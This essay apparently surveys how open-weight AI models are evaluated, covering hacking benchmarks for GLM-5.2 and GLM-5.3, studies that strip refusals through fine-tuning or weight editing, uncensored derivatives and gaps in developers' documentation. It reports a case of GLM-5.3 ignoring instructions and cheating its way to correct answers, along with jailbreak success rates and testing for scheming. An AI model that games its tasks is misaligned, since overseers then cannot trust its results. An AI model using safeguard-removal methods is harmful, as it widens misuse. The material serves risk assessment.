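Semgrep's test covers only one type of flaw, in which a website lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier. Finding this type of flaw is a different skill from turning a browser flaw into an attack. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that combines the share of real flaws a system finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Two setups of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, while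 Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%. The software around a model can therefore matter more than the choice of model.

A test can also be so hard that it doesn't distinguish between models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on 100 tasks that each required taking full control of an open-source program. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero. By the rule of three, a model with no successes in 100 independent tasks could still have a success rate of up to 3%, so these scores do not show that the two models are equally able.

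### What testers added to the weights

Everyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 had the same file as CAISI, but the file alone would not have produced any of these findings. The evaluators also needed:

- Computers that could run the model. Even CAISI's compressed copy, at one byte per weight, takes up about 750 gigabytes of memory. An H200, one of the processors CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill six of them. SecureWorld wrote that anyone could run GLM-5.2 on "consumer-grade hardware", which is far from true of a copy this size.
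- A check that the setup worked. A wrong setting or too much compression can make a model look weaker than it is. CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, in science and mathematics, and got matching scores.
- Private tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a test that CAISI had built itself and never published, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Its training data could have included questions from public tests, but not from this one.
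- Specialists. Security experts built AISI's simulated networks, and someone had to judge how much experience each short task requires.
- Other models for comparison. CAISI had results for 35 models on 15 benchmarks when it rated GLM-5.2's overall ability. Without them, a score of 21.4% would have meant little.
- Elicitation. CAISI's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower when it left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. AISI did little tuning of this sort and thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models as a result.

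Computing time was probably one of the smaller expenses of testing. AISI estimates that a full attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten attempts would cost less than $500. An equivalent attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so open weights can also make testing cheaper. CAISI could finish in three weeks largely because its tests and comparison scores already existed. A newcomer with the same model and computers would have had to create them first.

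The evaluations fill in several rows of a risk profile like the one described earlier for Heron. Users of GLM-5.2 now have evidence about its refusals and its ability to find and exploit software flaws. They still know little about how likely a successful attack is, which also depends on attackers and defences. The row on the effects of fine-tuning is still empty because CAISI tested only copies with their trained refusals intact, and the other teams reported no tests of altered copies.

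### How much the refusals hide

CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because it tried to misuse the model only through prompts. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* explains that testing altered copies is also useful, because further training can reveal whether a model lacks an ability or has been trained not to show it.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much difference this makes. Working at FAR.AI, they tested five sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, before and after removing the safeguards. They estimated each model's "effective dangerous capability" as

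accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions the model answers correctly on subjects related to weapons or hacking. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests the model answers rather than refuses. The safety gap is the difference between the altered model's score and the original model's.

The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while the altered models complied with up to 95%, with little change in accuracy. Meta's safety training had trained the models to refuse such requests without removing the underlying knowledge.

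Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to 85% for the largest. If removing the safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both, the score would rise by about 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one. The original models scored close to zero at almost every size, so someone who tested only those might conclude that larger models were no more dangerous than small ones.

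The score is a rough proxy. The accuracy questions are harmless and have four possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would get a quarter right. If it also complied with 95% of requests, it would score 0.24 without any relevant knowledge. A model may also be worse at giving dangerous instructions than at choosing the right answer to a related question, in which case the score exaggerates the danger. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the small number of model families tested. They also found that one of their two ways of removing safeguards made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, while the other did little damage, so the result depends on which method an attacker uses.

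Hardware limited this study too. The standard version of the toolkit could not alter the largest Llama model on the team's eight high-end processors, so the team needed a separate, compressed version.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI did a more ambitious test before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as a capable attacker could. They assumed this attacker had strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They made one copy that no longer refused requests, then trained other copies to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. They published the results but not the altered weights.

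In biology, refusals had hidden much of the model's ability. The released model scored zero on a set of open-ended questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the experts' level of about 20%. The altered model remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. It scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. On four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 with web access.

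The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. The released model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On small simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. GLM-5.2 had similar trouble in Irregular's long scenarios a year later.

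More attempts would have helped somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker searching published code for flaws can keep trying after hundreds of failures, but that many failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models, and it cited this finding in its decision to release the weights. The company was assessing its own product, though it asked outsiders to check its work. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing the model's biology and hacking abilities. METR did not assess all of the model's abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

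OpenAI gave the extra training only to its own model because it did not have the capacity to do the same for every open model in the comparison. The study therefore probably underestimated the worst that the others could do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. It may also have underestimated the worst case for gpt-oss itself, because the training sets were fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools around the model were also simple, and the team did not try to restore the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

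These findings also suggest that the missing tests of GLM-5.2 matter most for biology. The model refused some biology questions, so a copy without those refusals could well give dangerous answers that the released version withholds, and how good those answers would be is unknown. GLM-5.2 did not refuse to build attacks on software, so refusals probably hid little of its hacking ability, although specialised training might still improve that ability.

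### Inkling

Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released its first model on 15 July 2026. According to noze's *Inkling*, the model has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them at a time, and the company designed it for others to customise. Thinking Machines therefore had particular reason to consider what people might turn it into.

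Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of testing. The company's own tests covered weapons, hacking and general misuse, and included harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages, paired with harmless requests that looked similar. Four outside organisations had access before the release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable people, for example about self-harm.
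- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, for sabotage and for whether the model recognises that it is being evaluated.

The company also fine-tuned Inkling to estimate its worst-case abilities. It concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's ease of customisation or its handling of images and sound might make an existing ability easier to misuse, even if its test scores were equal to those of other models.

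Inkling's safety assessment was much broader than the one GLM-5.2 received from its developer, and it took place before anyone could download Inkling's weights. Its conclusion is still relative, however. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November for another open model, also uses a relative standard, rating hacking risk as "Limited" if the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

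That standard becomes easier to meet each time someone releases a more capable model. In August 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. A developer in July 2026 could make the comparison with GLM-5.2, which can carry out the first third of a 32-step attack on a company network. Two developers a year apart could both truthfully report that they had added no risk, even though the second developer's model was much more dangerous. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well.

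Even a careful fine-tuning study measures risk only at the level of effort its testers made. In its call for research proposals, Thinking Machines describes the relationship between an attacker's resources and the resulting risk as poorly understood. A study with a million-dollar budget measures risk only at that level of spending, and many of the people who download a model will have a few thousand dollars or less.

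### The two-week delay for GLM-5.3

Z.ai handled its next model, GLM-5.3, differently, releasing it in stages in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai also published hacking scores this time, including 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners.

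GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which nobody could have predicted from the size of the download. It has 320 billion weights, less than half as many as GLM-5.2. On the test of 100 open-source programs where GLM-5.2 had scored zero, Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview scored 6%. On the Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56.

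Two weeks gave defenders a short head start and partners time to look for obvious problems, but CAISI had needed longer to evaluate GLM-5.2, even with its tests already prepared. Outsiders were still learning about GLM-5.3 long after its weights were public. CAISI published an assessment of the model's hacking ability on 17 September. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and tested its own products in the study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

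At the end of October, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

In separate tests, the model also repeatedly ignored its instructions. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) treats this as the main finding. This risk differs from the one the staged release addressed, because a model that disregards instructions can cause trouble for a well-meaning user. The weights had been public for about two months by the time Irregular reported the behavior.

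## Surveys of how many open models have been tested

GLM-5.2 had at least four outside evaluations, far more than most open models receive. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. A family is a group of related models from one developer, often in several sizes.

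In their review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov and colleagues argue that most existing evaluations were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They proposed practices to cover those risks and checked each model family for four of these practices. One family met all four, and most met none.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that testing open models under malicious fine-tuning is "currently uncommon in practice", citing this review among other work. It adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously, so developers who want to run these tests have no standard procedure to follow.

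### What developers put in their reports

Casper and colleagues did a smaller survey in October 2025. Among organisations that had released a general-purpose model that year, they chose the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They searched the technical report and model card of each organisation's most popular 2025 model for five safety practices, and recorded whether the documents gave each practice no mention, a few sentences, a paragraph, or a whole section or paper.

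| Practice | What the developer does | Models whose documents mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data curation | Keeps hazardous material out of the training data | 6 of 10 |
| Tampering evaluations | Tests copies that someone has altered | 1 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Makes safeguards harder to remove | 0 of 10 |
| Staged deployment | Widens access in steps before releasing the weights | 0 of 10 |
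| Provenance methods | Makes it possible to trace copies back to the original | 0 of 10 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss was the one model with tampering evaluations. The documents for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 contained no more than three sentences on safe data curation. The survey also covered six image and video generators, chosen largely because people often use them to make deepfakes. The documents for two of them mentioned safe data curation, and none mentioned any of the other practices.

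Casper and colleagues state that "no mention" does not mean "not done", since a developer may run tests and not publish them. The gaps may also exist because developers don't use these practices, or because good methods don't exist yet. The last explanation is plausible for tamper-resistant training, because even the best models trained this way withstand only a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outsiders attack them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, found no tamper-resistant safeguards in Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick or xAI's Grok 1.

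A survey of developers' documents also leaves out tests by other people, such as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. But it can give developers too much credit, because Casper and colleagues recorded how much a developer wrote about a practice and did not judge how well it worked. The counts are therefore better evidence about what the public can learn from developers than about what developers know. An unpublished test does not help a hospital decide how to prepare for Heron, the imaginary open-weight model.

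Both surveys are also slightly out of date, because they stopped adding models before Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling before release to estimate its worst-case abilities. Casper and colleagues believed gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model with such a test, so Inkling is a second published example.

METR, one of the outside reviewers of the gpt-oss tests, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine of them. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. Even for gpt-oss, the best-documented model in the survey, the developer decided which recommendations to adopt.

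### Downloads and users

Hugging Face's collection of public models grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese news report on the platform's own figures. It had passed three million by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

Nobody needs to test all of these models. About 86% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. Testers could start with that 1.5%, though it still includes about 44,000 models.

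However, a model's download count is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Among models of known size, those with under one billion weights make up 83% of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion make up 1%. The models most capable of helping with a cyberattack are mostly in that 1%, and an attacker needs to download a model only once.

Download counts don't measure use very well. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, explain that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files. Automated software tests may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one to the total. They track about 1,500 of the main open language models and put cumulative downloads at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier, though they also give a total of more than 3 billion for the models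 they track.

Fortune (2026) reported an even higher figure in August, more than 3 billion downloads in six months for Alibaba's models alone. In Lambert and Brand's data, Alibaba's Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads in February, which would come to less than a billion over six months at the same rate. Growth may explain some of the difference, and the larger figure may cover more models or more download sites.

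A survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found that 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. When asked about their difficulties with open models, 27% named the cost of computing and 18% named evaluating or comparing models. The other 82% may include developers who never test models for hazards and so have no difficulty to report.

### Derivative models

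Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate the total should have reached about 175,000 by the end of November, which fits 凤凰网's figure of more than 170,000. Alibaba told Fortune in August that its models had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count.

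The totals depend on what people count as a derivative. Many derivatives are compressed copies that fit on smaller computers, and their makers did not intend to change how the model behaves. Lambert and Brand exclude copies merely repackaged for home use and any derivative with five or fewer downloads.

A developer's safety tests apply to the exact model tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model that passed can have derivatives that would have failed, and that no mechanism exists for evaluating derivatives before people use them. Removing safety training can take only a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Responsibility also becomes harder to trace when people modify a derivative and upload it again.

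Testing every derivative by hand is unrealistic. If checking one took an hour, it would take about 25 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, to keep up with the new Qwen derivatives. An hour is very little time, given that CAISI needed three weeks for GLM-5.2. Casper and colleagues list evaluation on this scale as an open technical problem.

Researchers could save work by grouping derivatives by parent model and concentrating on those that have changed the most. Checking whether two models are related takes little computation, since it only requires comparing their weights. But mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and current methods cannot handle models made by merging several parents.

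People can still learn something about a model's descendants by testing the original. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rely on a few base models, an unresolved flaw in one of those models spreads to every application that relies on it. A tester who finds such a flaw in a popular model can therefore warn the users of thousands of derivatives at once.

### Models with their safeguards removed

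Some people deliberately remove a model's safeguards and advertise that they have done so. Casper (2025) reports in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from November 2025, that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" and "abliterated" returned about 7,000 models. An "abliterated" model is one whose refusals someone has removed, usually by editing the weights directly.

This was about 0.3% of the models on the site at the time. The count is based on names, so it misses altered models whose names include neither word. It also leaves out models shared privately or on other sites. It may include several compressed copies of the same altered model, and models whose makers tried to remove the refusals but did not fully succeed.

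A survey of original models may record that a developer trained a model to refuse harmful requests, even though a copy without those refusals is easy to find. Whether such a copy exists for the most capable models matters more than how many copies there are, and a total of 7,000 copies does not show whether one does.

### Model cards and transparency scores

Nearly every popular model comes with some documentation. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

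| What the model came with | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields in the card | 75.2% |
| A policy on acceptable uses | 21.2% |

A model card can discuss safety without reporting a test, which may explain why three quarters seems high next to RAND's finding that most families met none of its four practices. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consisted of general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and did not explain how the model had been tested or when its safeguards failed. They also searched the cards of the 500 models for safety-related words, and 256 had at least one word from the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. A keyword search cannot distinguish a laboratory evaluation from a disclaimer, so 256 is an upper limit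 on how many cards reported testing for these dangers.

A model's downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related words its card contained, even though more people depend on popular models. The developer mattered much more. Meta's and Google's cards had many such words, while Qwen's had few. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards do not mention it. Demand from users apparently does little to make developers document risks, as one would expect from the free-rider problem.

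The law does not fill this gap for most models. The European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI require developers to disclose safety risks, but mainly for models trained with more than 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, respectively. Most of the three million models on Hugging Face fall far below these thresholds.

Other surveys score how much developers disclose overall. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave thirteen companies an average score of about 40 out of 100 in its December 2025 edition. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, scored 95, but Meta and DeepSeek, which had also published weights, scored much lower. The European Open Source AI Index, run from Radboud University in the Netherlands, rates models on fourteen aspects of openness, such as training data, code and licences. None of the fourteen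 covers whether anyone has tested the model for dangerous abilities.

It is therefore doubtful that greater openness goes with more risk testing. The documents for IBM's Granite 3.3 were among the nine in which Casper and colleagues found no tampering evaluation, even though IBM had the highest transparency score. OpenAI did not release the training data for gpt-oss, yet it published the most thorough tampering study of the ten. Ten models are too few to establish a correlation either way. Still, more open developers plausibly might not test more, because publishing training data and code takes little work once they exist, while testing for hazards requires specialists, computers and time. A research institute that publishes everything may be less able to afford such tests than a company that publishes only the weights.

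### Biological AI tools

The same pattern appears among AI models for biology. Scientists train these models on data such as protein structures or DNA sequences and use them to predict how a mutation will affect a virus or to design new proteins. Most do not hold conversations, so they cannot refuse a request as a chatbot can. Safeguards include leaving data on dangerous viruses out of the training set and checking who wants access.

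A 2025 risk index from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading AI tools for biology and placed 13 in the category of greatest concern. Eight of those 13 were fully open. In a separate count of 375 biological AI models, Epoch AI found that only about 3% had any safeguards.

The two figures measure different things. Many of the 375 models may need no safeguards because they couldn't help someone cause harm. The risk index is more informative about risk, since its assessors looked at what each tool could do. It also shows an advantage of openness, because outsiders could assess the tools from published papers and code without asking the developers for access. But the tools had been available for some time before anyone compared their risks systematically, and people could already have copied the eight open ones.

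### Research that needs the weights

The best evidence that openness produces knowledge comes from counts of how researchers use open models. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed 516 papers that mentioned one of eight open model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. In 242 of these papers, researchers used a model in a way that required its weights. The study compared these with 137 papers that used closed models.

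The CSET study sorted the research into eight uses. The last column below, which is not from the study, gives examples of how each use could help with a risk profile.

| Use | Does it need the weights? | Possible contribution to a risk profile |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | Measure what the model refuses and what it can do |
| Fine-tuning | Mostly | Find out what the model can do without its refusals |
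| Examining internals | Mostly | Look for hidden behaviour |
| Continued pretraining | Yes | See whether hazardous knowledge can be put back |
| Compression | Yes | Check whether smaller copies keep their safeguards |
| Combining models | Yes | Test whether merging weakens safety training |
| Modifying the model | Yes | Disable a part and see which abilities disappear |
| Benchmarking hardware | Yes | Work out what equipment an attacker would need |

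Two uses only "mostly" need the weights because some closed providers let customers fine-tune a model or see a little of its internal workings. Miller and colleagues describe this access as very limited. In the papers on closed models, researchers did almost nothing except prompt the models. A provider can also withdraw an old version, which makes the results impossible to repeat.

This is strong evidence that open weights allow kinds of research that closed models currently do not. In particular, outsiders can measure how a model behaves after tampering, a test that most developers leave out of their reports. Closed developers could give researchers deeper access without publishing the weights, but Miller and colleagues note that these developers have commercial reasons not to, since it could expose their intellectual property.

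The study provides less information about how much of this research uncovers hazards, because it counted research of every kind. A paper on making Llama 2 run faster counted as much as one on removing its refusals. The study also covered only popular model families and, for the larger ones, only the 100 most-cited papers, so its results describe models that already attract attention. Researchers have the same access to a little-known derivative, but there may be no papers about it.

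Most of the models in the study had between 7 and 70 billion weights, so a researcher could run them on one or a few graphics processors. Many of the most capable open models of 2026 are more than ten times larger. Nearly 90% of the papers whose experiments required model weights had authors at universities, which may struggle to afford the computers these newer models require.

Developers who publish a model's weights do not always give permission to test it. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise not to take legal action against well-meaning safety researchers, and that some include legal terms or technical obstacles that discourage people from testing the safeguards.

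### What outsiders know about closed models

Paskov and colleagues reviewed only open-weight families, so their result does not show that developers of closed models test more. According to an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Many of the companies that support open weights profit from them, but this point is hard to dispute, because nobody outside can run tampering tests on a closed model if its developer does not.

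METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report offers a rare look at how much the public doesn't see. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

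METR also saw material that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Some of the withheld examples made METR think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have come away with too favourable an impression, and could not have corrected it by running tests. Outsiders can test a developer's claims about an open-weight model itself, but they cannot check claims about the company's internal monitoring, because that is not part of the release.

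The review also counts in favour of closed developers in one respect, because Anthropic wrote a detailed risk report, showed an outside organisation more than it showed the public, and let that organisation publish a critical assessment. Most of the 37 open-weight families met none of RAND's four practices. Access to weights lets outsiders investigate a model themselves, and a report like Anthropic's gives them findings to examine, but a model can have either without the other.

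Defenders of closed models reply that a developer who controls a model can manage risks that nobody predicted. It can check who its customers are, watch for signs of misuse, and repair or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* similarly argues that a closed provider can detect when a customer uses its fine-tuning service to strip out safeguards and can cut off that customer's access, while the developer of an open-weight model can do neither.

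Being able to withdraw a model helps only after somebody has noticed the harm, so its usefulness depends on how well the provider monitors its models. METR has doubts about Anthropic's monitoring.

Government reviews could give the public some assurance about closed models without making the weights public, but the results may stay secret too. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that little is known about the US government's voluntary safety review of new AI models, except that it apparently leaves out open-weight ones. If so, officials do not examine open-weight models before release, the last point at which developers could fix any problems found, though they do examine closed models, which developers can still fix afterward.
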